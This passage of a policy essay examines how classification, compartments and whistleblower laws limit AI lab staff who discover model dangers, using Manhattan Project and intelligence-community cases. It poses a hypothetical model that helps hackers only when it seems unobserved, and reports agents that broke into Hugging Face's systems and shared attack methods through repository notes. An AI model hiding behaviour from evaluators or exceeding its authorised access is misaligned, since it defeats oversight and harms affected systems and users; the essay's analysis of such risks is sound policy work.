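Suppose the researcher who found the hidden hacking ability resigns a week before launch and drafts a public statement. The table shows what she could publish under three of the arrangements. Under classified sales, she has never worked on the secret network and her finding is unclassified. Under classified research and in a government agency project, she has signed Standard Form 312 and an official has properly classified the finding.

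| What she wants to publish | Classified sales | Classified research | Government agency project |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have lost confidence in the people in charge." | Yes, unless her contract forbids criticism | Yes, unless her contract forbids criticism | Yes |
| "Congress should require independent tests before a launch." | Yes | Yes, though an agency may have to review it first | Yes, though an agency may have to review it first |
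| "I reported a safety problem and my managers overruled me." | Perhaps a breach of contract | Only if it reveals nothing classified, and perhaps still a breach of contract | Only if it reveals nothing classified, and perhaps still a breach of rules on internal decisions |
| "The published safety tests understate the danger." | Probably a breach of contract | Probably a crime | Probably a crime |
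| "The model helps hackers when it does not seem to be under test." | Probably a breach of contract | A crime | A crime |
| The transcripts that prove it | A breach of contract, and perhaps a trade-secret case | A crime | A crime |

Her first sentence may be safest in the government project. The First Amendment limits what the government can demand of its employees, and the *Marchetti* court expressly recognised a former officer's right to criticise the CIA. A private lab can offer her money to give up her right to criticise it. If her research is classified but she still works for a private lab, she could be bound by both the lab's ban on criticism and the government's secrecy rules.

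How much the third sentence reveals depends on what readers already know. If the lab has forty products, it reveals very little. If everyone knows that she spent the year testing one model for hacking, they can work out from it which model has a problem and roughly what kind. She could make the sentence safer by writing only that she had disagreed with her managers, but then she would sound like someone with an ordinary workplace grievance.

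The fourth sentence contains no technical detail, but it reveals the conclusion of a classified finding, and a paraphrase is as secret as the original. She could still criticise the published tests for reasons any outside expert could give, such as their small number or the lack of independent checking, as long as she did not hint at what she had seen.

An outsider could repeat a newspaper's description of the model's behaviour, but the researcher would be confirming it by doing so. Niemeyer relied on the same distinction in upholding prepublication review. A former official who repeats public speculation can "lend credence" to it, because readers assume she knows whether it is true. The government therefore has a reason to stop her because of the same inside knowledge that gives the public a reason to listen.

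Under classified sales, a lawsuit is the worst she faces for most of the statement, and a lab might hesitate to sue a former employee who had warned about a danger. Whistleblower law may also protect her if she sends the last three items to a regulator instead of posting them. Her position changes if her evidence came from the military's copy of the model, because a transcript from the secret network would be classified even though the same model was sold to the public.

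Review would also delay her. The Pentagon asks authors to submit articles at least 10 working days before publication, and her launch is a week away. She could publish the first sentence at once, since it mentions neither the government nor the model. To publish the third, she would have to submit it and wait, and customers would probably be using the model before she got an answer.

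## Who is allowed to know: compartments and the ability to object

Rules on publication matter only if an employee has learned something worth publishing, and the need-to-know rule can prevent that. It limits cleared staff to the information their task requires. Agencies enforce it by dividing secrets into compartments, each with its own list of authorised people.

Compartments can weaken an employee's ability to object in three ways. She may be unable to learn what the government does with the system she works on, so she never finds a reason to object. She may see only one piece of the evidence, such as an odd test result, and be unable to judge whether it matters. Or she may understand the danger well but not be allowed to discuss it with colleagues who could check her reasoning or join her objection.

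All three happened in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Its compartments were unusually strict, but some of its scientists still protested before the bombs fell on Japan.

### How the Manhattan Project divided its knowledge

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the army, called compartments "the very heart of security". His rules allowed each person only the information their job required, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Managers organised staff into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. They also split up factory blueprints so that nobody could work out a plant's purpose from one set.

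Most workers did not know exactly what their building produced. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, officials gave staff a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Workers who might have objected to bombing a city did not know that their work had anything to do with it.

Scientists knew more, but often only about parts of the project. In June 1943 Groves agreed with Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, on what information Chicago and Los Alamos could share. The agreement named the people who could exchange information and barred exchanges about weapons and timetables. Only Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader could share information on the most sensitive matters, and they had to travel to Chicago to do so.

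Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, later told Congress that these barriers had delayed the uranium bomb by eighteen months. Scientists had failed to put two and two together, he said, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". Szilard was a fierce critic of the army and nobody can test his figure, but a danger could also go unnoticed if the facts needed to recognize it were split between compartments. Groves, by contrast, thought compartments made people work faster by keeping them focused on their own tasks.

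He applied the rule to politicians as well. In 1944 officials briefed seven leaders of the House and Senate, who then kept nearly all other members of Congress from learning what the money was for.

### Why the Chicago laboratory could still object

The Chicago scientists had worked out how to make plutonium in a reactor, so they knew a bomb was coming. By 1945 they had finished most of that work and had time to think about its consequences. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible without warning, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts. The Chicago scientists' director, Compton, sat on the committee's scientific panel and wanted scientists to have a say. He briefed his staff on the committee's findings on 2 June,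 according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Nine days later, seven of them finished a report under the physicist James Franck. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as a small group aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that other countries could build the bomb within a few years, so American safety depended on an international agreement to control it. They believed a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed, so they proposed first demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations.

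Their protest stayed secret. The surviving original is one of six copies, and its cover cites the Espionage Act. A military censor inked out one sentence and weakened the statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone". The four-member scientific panel, which included Compton and Oppenheimer, rejected a demonstration. It told the Interim Committee that scientists disagreed, but the people who summarised their case for the committee had decided against it.

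### Who signed Szilard's petition

Szilard, who had helped to write the Franck Report, then drafted a petition to President Truman. In a cover letter to colleagues at the other sites (Szilard 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he argued that the public's ignorance increased the scientists' responsibility, because they "alone are in a position to form an opinion". He assured them that they risked nothing worse than the displeasure of the people in charge.

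Szilard's first draft opposed any use of the bomb in the war. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use it unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed in Chicago. They included the head of the biology division and Eugene Wigner, a leading physicist, but about twenty were junior scientists or research assistants. Howard Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, later counted about 150 names on the versions in the National Archives (*The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*).

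That is a small number for a project with tens of thousands of workers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) notes that compartments had already limited the possible signers, since few people at any site knew enough to consider the question. At Oak Ridge the petition spread quickly until military officers stopped it. They said that a petition against using the bomb implied the army had a usable one.

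Knowing the facts made it possible for scientists to protest, but the attitude of their laboratory's director also mattered. Los Alamos scientists knew more about the weapon than anyone in Chicago, yet they produced no petition. The physicist Edward Teller considered circulating Szilard's petition at Los Alamos and later said that Oppenheimer, the director, had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics.

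### Why the petition never reached Truman

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and on 19 July he reluctantly gave the petition to Compton. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman was still in Germany at the Potsdam conference, and Stimson's assistant put the petition in a secret file.

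Nichols had recommended sending the papers to the president, partly because this would encourage scientists to keep their political ideas to "proper channels". But his covering letter also claimed that the papers generally supported the existing plans. He relied on a secret poll of 150 scientists, whose votes Farrington Daniels (1945) tallied in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, while 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and 26% wanted a demonstration in the United States first.

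Nichols later added the first two groups and reported that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Someone who added the second and third groups could report that 72% wanted a demonstration and a chance to surrender before full use. "Military demonstration in Japan" was vague enough to allow either reading. The scientists could not correct Nichols's interpretation because it went up the chain of command in a secret letter.

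In May 1946 an officer wrote that the petition had gone no further because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the scientific panel, and Truman had been away. The second reason is the most troubling, because the panel had been the petitioners' official route to the committee and had rejected their main proposal.

Delivering the petition would probably have changed nothing. Szilard did not expect it to, and Gest thought the project had too much momentum by then. Ralph Bard, the under-secretary of the navy, had opposed using the bomb without warning and got an interview with Truman to explain his doubts about the war plans, but Truman listened and went ahead. Bard's rank did let him make his case in person, while the people who had built the bomb had to trust others to deliver theirs.

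Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, but Groves had it classified as Secret. When Szilard asked why, an officer guessed, in a letter also marked secret, that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The government did not declassify the petition until 1958. Groves also looked for evidence that Szilard had passed secrets to the British but found none. Few of the other signers continued in weapons work. Some still objected to it, but many could not get clearance, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

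### A model on a secret network

Unlike most workers at Oak Ridge, researchers who train an AI model today know what they are building, but they may not know what happens to it afterwards. Claude was available to the Pentagon on Amazon's cloud for Top Secret work and through Palantir, a software company. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that in January 2026 Claude appeared on the screens of officials who were monitoring the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela.

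Accounts conflict about what Anthropic knew. An Anthropic employee asked someone at Palantir how the military had used the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Anthropic said it had discussed only routine technical matters with partners, not specific operations. A source told Fox News, in a story carried by WFMD, that the company could see how customers used Claude on both classified and unclassified systems. These claims might all be partly true, since someone reading a technical record could see that a user asked for a summary without being able to tell that a raid depended on it. Google employees have complained that they cannot see how customers use their models for classified work.

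The reaction to the alleged question may matter more to employees than whether anyone asked it. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) reports that a senior official said the question had caused "real concerns" that Anthropic might disapprove of the raid. The official also said the Pentagon would reconsider the partnership. Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, later said Palantir had told the Pentagon about the inquiry. An engineer who wants to ask how the military uses her work can expect that her question may reach the customer and hurt her employer.

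### A few cleared colleagues

One remedy is to give some of the company's own staff security clearances. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI promises that cleared engineers will help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". The company also keeps the model on its own cloud systems and runs classifiers, programs that detect forbidden requests. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*, OpenAI says these let it verify that the military stays within the agreed limits.

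Having a cleared researcher on the project is much better than having none. She might notice that the model fails on military data, or that a classifier misses a dangerous kind of request, and get the problem fixed. But she might see only the exchanges connected with her task. A request to match names with telephone records looks the same in a lawful investigation as in an unlawful one, so she might need to know more about the investigation to tell which it is.

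If a cleared researcher did recognise a misuse, she could not describe it to most of her team, and a handful of cleared people could not gather seventy signatures. Managers could reassure everyone else that the company's cleared researchers were satisfied. The War Department gave a similar answer in 1946 by pointing to the scientific panel. In both cases, the people being reassured could not ask what their representatives had seen or whether they had disagreed.

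### The 30-day government review

The government's voluntary review of new models may restrict what staff can learn even when their research is unclassified. Axios reports that during the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this seems to mean the developer's own staff. Because the text is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether the limit covers everyone or exempts safety testers.

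If safety testers have no access to a nearly finished model during its review, an objector could run out of time, because the review could take up the last month before launch. The researcher who found that a model hides its willingness to help hackers would need a colleague to repeat her test. If the colleague had no access until the review ended, managers could fairly say that nobody had confirmed the finding, and then launch the model.

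The limit could also make staff and the public safer. Labs often use new models internally before release, and Nolan notes that many earlier proposals for regulation overlooked this. Keeping a dangerous model away from most employees for a month would reduce accidents and theft. An exception for a named group of testers would preserve most of that benefit, provided managers could not remove testers for finding problems.

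### Theft, and dangers found in training

Supporters of compartments can reply that they limit what any one spy can steal, and that researchers find most safety problems while training and testing a model, before the government puts it to any secret use.

Los Alamos supports the argument that compartments help prevent theft. Oppenheimer let his scientists discuss their work more openly than other sites did, and two of them, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. But Soviet agents also obtained information from the laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, where the usual compartments applied. Fuchs worked on the design himself, so even a strict need-to-know rule would have let him see much of the information he passed on.

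AI labs can protect their most valuable secret, the model weights, without hiding every finding. Someone who reads a memo about a model's behaviour does not get its weights. A memo that explains how training produced the behaviour is riskier, because a rival might copy the method, but the author could often leave that explanation out.

The claim about training is broadly right under the first two arrangements and much weaker under the other three.

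| Arrangement | Who can discuss a danger found in training | Who can learn how the government uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Classified sales | Colleagues throughout the company | A few cleared staff, in part |
| Vetted company | Colleagues throughout the company, though a review may stop them repeating the test | Nobody, unless the company also has a secret contract |
| Classified research | Cleared colleagues who need to know | Staff whose task requires it |
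| Contractor-run state laboratory | Whoever the director and the government allow | Staff whose task requires it, though many may know the general purpose |
| Government agency project | Whoever the agency allows | Staff whose task requires it |

Even under classified sales, some dangers appear only when a model is in use. It may behave differently with secret data, new tools or users in combat, and a researcher at headquarters cannot test for conditions she does not know about. Objections to how the model is used, for example to surveil Americans, do not arise during training.

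When research is classified, training happens inside the compartment, so finding a problem early no longer helps much. Evidence of a danger can also be scattered across teams. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to an account that Nolan relays, OpenAI researchers traced the episode back to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where agents shared partial methods of attack. The case supports the view that serious problems can appear before release, and it suggests that someone allowed to read only one team's records might have seen a few strange notes and thought little of them.

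In a state laboratory or an agency project, employees' ability to object would depend heavily on who set the boundaries between compartments. Oppenheimer set up a weekly meeting at Los Alamos where scientists discussed technical problems from across the laboratory. Groves complained that they were talking too much about the overall project, and the two men compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. A technician who noticed a problem while running a test would have had to persuade a scientist to raise it at the meeting.

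## Reporting channels: who may lawfully hear a complaint about secret work

An employee who learns of a danger despite the compartments still needs someone she may lawfully tell. American whistleblower laws usually protect her only if she is a type of worker the law covers and reports a listed subject to a listed recipient. Several officials outside the lab may hear her complaint while her work is unclassified, but few of them may receive classified information.

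### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at frontier labs. It protects every employee with a California contract who reports a breach of SB 53 itself. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that when the reported danger breaks no law, the law protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI finds this definition ambiguous. A safety tester seems to qualify, but an engineer who comes across the same danger while fixing a training run may not.

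The danger must also be a "catastrophic risk", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

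That condition could defeat a complaint by the researcher from the earlier sections, who found that a model helps people break into computer networks when it does not seem to be under test. If a human hacker directs the attack, the lab can argue that a human was overseeing it. The law also treats a model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring as a critical safety incident. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, this category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The researcher caught the model by varying her prompts until its behaviour changed, so the lab could say she had designed such an evaluation.

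She might do better by alleging a breach of SB 53, which forbids labs to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But lawmakers narrowed that ban to exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and her managers honestly think the effect is small.

According to FindLaw, an employee whose report qualifies can take it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee every month, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. It is usually hard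 to prove why someone was fired, but once she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The committee lists the removal of contractors among the changes. This excludes outside testers hired to attack a lab's model before launch, though they may understand the danger better than most of the lab's permanent staff.

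### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign state steal model weights.

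In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) consider the clause on dangers the most important part, because law tends to lag behind new technology. They imagine a lab whose tests show that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The lab adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, misdescribes the results in public and releases the model anyway. After a disaster, a creative prosecutor might find a crime in this, but an employee who had warned a government agency beforehand could not count on legal protection if the lab fired her.

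Under the bill, she could tell her managers, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Bullock and Arnold note that the bill would probably not protect disclosures to journalists or watchdog groups, or reports of highly speculative future harms. They accept these limits because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee hand trade secrets to a competitor. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (2025), Wilson, Gibson and colleagues think this common fear may be overblown. An employee can often report that a test found a serious risk without explaining how the lab built the model. If she does need trade secrets as evidence, she can share them with officials alone.

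Chuck Grassley's office, in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, says the bill merges existing AI and whistleblower laws. Its remedies for retaliation include reinstatement, back pay and damages, and no employment contract could waive these remedies. An employee would first complain to the Labor Department. Wilson and colleagues note that the department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, who had reported safety problems at Boeing. They recommend letting an employee go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days.

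The AI Whistleblower Protection Act had not passed when The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) appeared on 5 November. In late September, Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill has broad support, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups backing it. But Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, and a different committee has jurisdiction over the bill.

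He and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also offered nearly the same text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance, but the defence bill then stalled.

POGO, a group that monitors government, reports that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to bring its own version to the floor. Negotiators might therefore work from a Senate committee's earlier text, and Grassley would have to persuade them to add the amendment. The final bill was still unsettled on 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

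If Congress passes neither bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters must reintroduce them in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats have promised many investigations of AI companies, but these promises do not protect the employees who supply the evidence.

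Another bill could weaken the existing protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House proposal to override, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. A sponsor's office said the proposal would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Sayidali and colleagues note that the draft contains its own whistleblower protections, but consider Grassley's bill stronger.

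These laws will help only employees who know about them. Wilson and colleagues quote a survey in which one AI worker reported knowing of no government channel for whistleblowers and believing that using one would have breached the worker's confidentiality agreement.

### Staff in Europe and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee can often describe an ignored danger as a breach. She may go to an outside authority without telling her employer first. She may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she has good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. But the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, and the AI Act exempts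 systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

British law protects a worker who reports a concern if she reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger and that reporting it is in the public interest, even if nobody has broken a law. She can tell her employer, her lawyer, or an official on a government list, which includes regulators and members of Parliament. She can tell a journalist only under stricter conditions. A Google DeepMind researcher in London with an unclassified finding may therefore be better protected than an American colleague whose finding falls below California's threshold.

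The Official Secrets Act would remove most of this advantage for secret work. An employee who joined one of the intelligence services would lose ordinary whistleblowing protection altogether.

### Who may not hear a secret

If an official classifies the researcher's finding, California's attorney general is still on SB 53's list of people who can receive reports. But his staff may receive the finding only if they have clearances and the responsible agency agrees that they need it. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, so it might not protect her report even if she found a cleared state official.

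Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts, so it would not protect an employee who unlawfully gave classified test results to an uncleared regulator. A Labor Department investigator would also need a clearance to examine the facts behind a retaliation complaint.

A researcher's own lawyer may not be allowed to hear the classified facts of her complaint. A private lawyer needs both a clearance and government permission to see the specific information, and the government is unlikely to hurry if the client is accusing it of retaliation. The researcher can still tell an uncleared lawyer that her employer demoted her after she made a report, but not what the report contained.

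Federal judges can read classified evidence without a clearance, but jurors and state judges generally cannot. In a civil case, the government can claim the state secrets privilege to keep sensitive evidence out of court. If neither side can make its case without that evidence, the judge may dismiss the lawsuit. Employees cannot lawfully disclose classified information to journalists.

Members of Congress do not need security clearances because they are elected, but their aides do. Members have no automatic right to see every secret, and information about classified programmes usually goes to the committees that oversee intelligence or the armed forces. A researcher's local representative may not sit on any of these committees.

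A congressional committee can question officials, cut a programme's funding or change the law, but it cannot freely tell the public what it has learned. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. Few members have done the same, partly because their chamber can discipline them and agencies may stop trusting them.

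### Four kinds of worker, four sets of rights

Federal whistleblower law depends heavily on who employs the worker and which agency she serves. The numbers in the table are titles and sections of the United States Code, the official collection of federal statutes.

| Worker | Main rules | Who may hear a classified report | Who decides a retaliation claim | What she can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
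| Federal employee outside the intelligence agencies | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | An inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or a designated official, and Congress in some cases | The Merit Systems Protection Board, then a federal appeals court | Her job, back pay, damages and legal fees |
| Intelligence agency employee | 1998 intelligence whistleblower act; Presidential Policy Directive 19; 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Certain superiors, an inspector general, the director of national intelligence, and the intelligence committees through a set procedure | The agency, with possible review by three inspectors general | Whatever correction the agency head accepts |
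| Defence contractor's employee | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Cleared people among the listed recipients, such as an inspector general, a contract official or a responsible manager | The agency head after an inspector general's investigation, then a jury if she sues | Her job, back pay, damages and legal fees |
| Intelligence contractor's employee | 1998 act; 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Much the same recipients as for intelligence employees | The executive branch | Correction through the executive branch, with no clear right to sue |

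An inspector general investigates an agency from within. The Office of Special Counsel investigates retaliation against federal employees, and the Merit Systems Protection Board hears their cases. For contractors to civilian agencies, 41 U.S.C. 4712 provides much the same rights as the defence contractor law.

Neither contractor law protects a disclosure about an intelligence agency's activities, or about something the employee discovered while working on such an agency's contract. A lab engineer who reports a model flaw she found while supporting the Army may eventually be able to take a retaliation claim to a jury. She probably could not if she had found the flaw while supporting the NSA, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

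A separate statute, 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), forbids officials to withdraw a security clearance as punishment for a protected disclosure. It covers federal employees and many employees of contractors. An agency can restore access and pay up to $300,000 in damages, and inspectors general can review its decision. But the statute does not give courts power to review the case, so most of the limit *Egan* placed on courts remains.

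The 1998 act gives intelligence staff a way to bring complaints to Congress. An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If so, the inspector general sends it to the agency's head, who must forward it to the intelligence committees within seven days. If not, the complainant may contact the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow the agency head's instructions for doing so securely. The act did not forbid retaliation, but Obama's 2012 directive and later statutes added that protection.

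### When the danger is lawful and uncertain

Most of these laws grew out of cases about fraud, waste and abuse of power. If an official steals money, an investigator can compare his conduct with a rule. But a lab that launches a risky AI model may have broken no rule, and its staff may honestly disagree about the risk.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" helps employees who object, because the danger need not involve anyone breaking the law. The federal appeals court that hears most such cases has asked how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. It set out these factors in the case of Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police. In 2003 she told a newspaper that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe, and the government later dismissed her. Chambers, who could point to particular places that lacked patrols, won her case in 2011.

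The AI researcher's warning is specific in one way, because she has a repeatable test that shows what the model does when a prompt looks like ordinary traffic. But she cannot name the victim or the attacker, and she has no past disasters from which to estimate the odds. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have never required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. A judge could still decide that a small chance of harm by an unknown person some months from now is too remote. A colleague who thinks the lab's next model might escape human control would have an even harder time, although she fears a greater harm.

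Secrecy makes it harder for a researcher to show how likely an attack is. The likelihood may depend on which customers will get the model, how well another team's safeguards work, or what foreign hackers are planning, and she may have no right to see any of this. She has to show only a reasonable belief, but managers can say she would have changed her mind if she had known what they knew.

The "urgent concern" test is broader than the others in one respect, because it covers a "serious or flagrant problem" or deficiency in an intelligence activity as well as illegality and lies to Congress. An analyst who finds that a model invents evidence about surveillance targets could probably use this test. But the test excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", so officials could dismiss a complaint that a lawful programme is too dangerous. Training a model for general research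 is also unlikely to count as an intelligence activity, even if the training is classified.

These exclusions exist because treating every disagreement about risk as whistleblowing would stop managers from reassigning anyone who had lost an argument, and would make inspectors general judge technical disputes they did not understand. But such disputes are often the earliest warning of an AI danger, and by the time everyone agrees about the evidence, a report may come too late.

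### Roy Woodruff at Livermore

In the early 1980s Roy Woodruff was in charge of nuclear weapons design at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the University of California ran for the Department of Energy. His staff were working on a secret weapon, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion that would destroy Soviet missiles. Edward Teller, the laboratory's co-founder, told the White House in 1983 that the project was entering its engineering phase. Woodruff thought it was nowhere near that stage.

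Woodruff drafted a letter to correct Teller's claim, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not send it. When Teller made larger claims to senior officials the following year, Woodruff again failed to get an official correction sent. He resigned his post in October 1985 but stayed at the laboratory, where he ended up in a much less important job.

The officials Teller was writing to could also lawfully read a correction from Woodruff, so secrecy did not prevent the White House from hearing him. But Woodruff needed the support of his director, Batzel, who gave Teller more freedom to write to Washington than he gave Woodruff. Woodruff also had no obvious crime to report. Teller could say that he was an optimist, and an inspector general would have needed to judge the physics to dispute that.

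In 1987 the dispute reached the press and Congress. The university upheld Woodruff's complaint about his treatment, and Congress's auditors investigated Teller's statements but did not settle the argument. Woodruff had used internal channels for years while the government kept funding the laser, which never became a weapon. Only outside attention forced a wider review. An AI researcher who believed her laboratory was overstating a model's reliability to the military could easily end up in the same position.

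### Thomas Drake and Edward Snowden

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA employee, used the official channels first. He believed the agency was wasting large sums on Trailblazer, a system for analysing communications, after rejecting a cheaper one with better privacy controls. In 2002 and 2003 he spoke to congressional staff and helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate a complaint by former colleagues. The inspector general's report supported important parts of the complaint, but it was secret.

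Drake then contacted a newspaper reporter and, he said, gave her only unclassified information. FBI agents searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act. The next year they dropped the felony charges, and he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, misusing a government computer, and received a year's probation. He had lost his career and spent most of his savings.

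Prosecutors said they were punishing Drake for keeping secrets at home, not for helping an inspector general. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had helped criminal investigators identify Drake as a source and had improperly destroyed documents. If Crane was right, the office that was meant to protect Drake helped expose him. Even without that allegation, Drake's experience would discourage a cautious employee. The inspector general's investigators had taken his evidence seriously, but he still could not tell the public what they had found.

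Snowden had a weaker legal position because he worked for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, when he gave NSA documents to journalists in 2013. The 1998 act allowed him to report an urgent concern but did not protect him from dismissal. Obama's directive protected intelligence employees from being fired or demoted for such reports, but did not cover contractors' staff. Snowden says he raised his worries with colleagues and superiors. The NSA said it found only one relevant email, a question about which laws took priority.

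Congress extended protection from retaliation to intelligence contractors' staff in January 2018. That protection would have helped Snowden keep his job if he had gone to an inspector general, but it would not necessarily have changed the surveillance. A secret court had already approved the collection of Americans' telephone records, and the intelligence committees knew about it. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of one of them, had warned in 2011 that the government's interpretation of the law would stun the public, but he could not explain why because the interpretation was secret.

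In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the telephone-records programme Snowden had revealed went beyond what Congress had authorised. His supporters can therefore say that the officials who could lawfully hear complaints about it had failed. His critics reply that many of the documents he took had nothing to do with Americans' telephone records, and that he exposed legitimate spying abroad. Similarly, if a committee has already approved a secret AI model, an employee who reports its dangers to that committee is asking the members to admit a mistake. But if she gives journalists every file she can reach, she may also expose many secrets unrelated to the danger.

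### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

An intelligence officer made the best-known use of the 1998 act in August 2019, complaining that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint urgent and credible within the 14 days the law allows.

The acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, did not forward the complaint within seven days. Justice Department lawyers had advised that it was not an "urgent concern", because the president's telephone call was not an intelligence activity under Maguire's authority. Atkinson disagreed and told the committees on 9 September that a complaint existed, without describing it. About two weeks later, after the news caused an uproar, the White House released a record of the call and let Congress have the complaint. The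 House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him.

The officer stayed within the law, and the complaint reached Congress only a few weeks late. It got there because Atkinson was willing to tell the committees that officials were withholding something, and because one party in Congress had strong reasons to pursue it. A complaint about a model's hidden behaviour would probably attract less interest. Government lawyers could also repeat their argument, this time saying that training a model is not an intelligence activity.

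Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020 and said he had done "a terrible job". The complainant's lawyers had tried to protect their client's identity, but Trump's allies circulated a name. Federal law forbids an inspector general from revealing a complainant's identity without consent unless disclosure is unavoidable, but that duty does not apply to a president's allies.

### How independent are inspectors general now?

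In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general at once, including the Pentagon's. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September 2025 federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued. She reasoned that Trump could give proper notice and fire them again.

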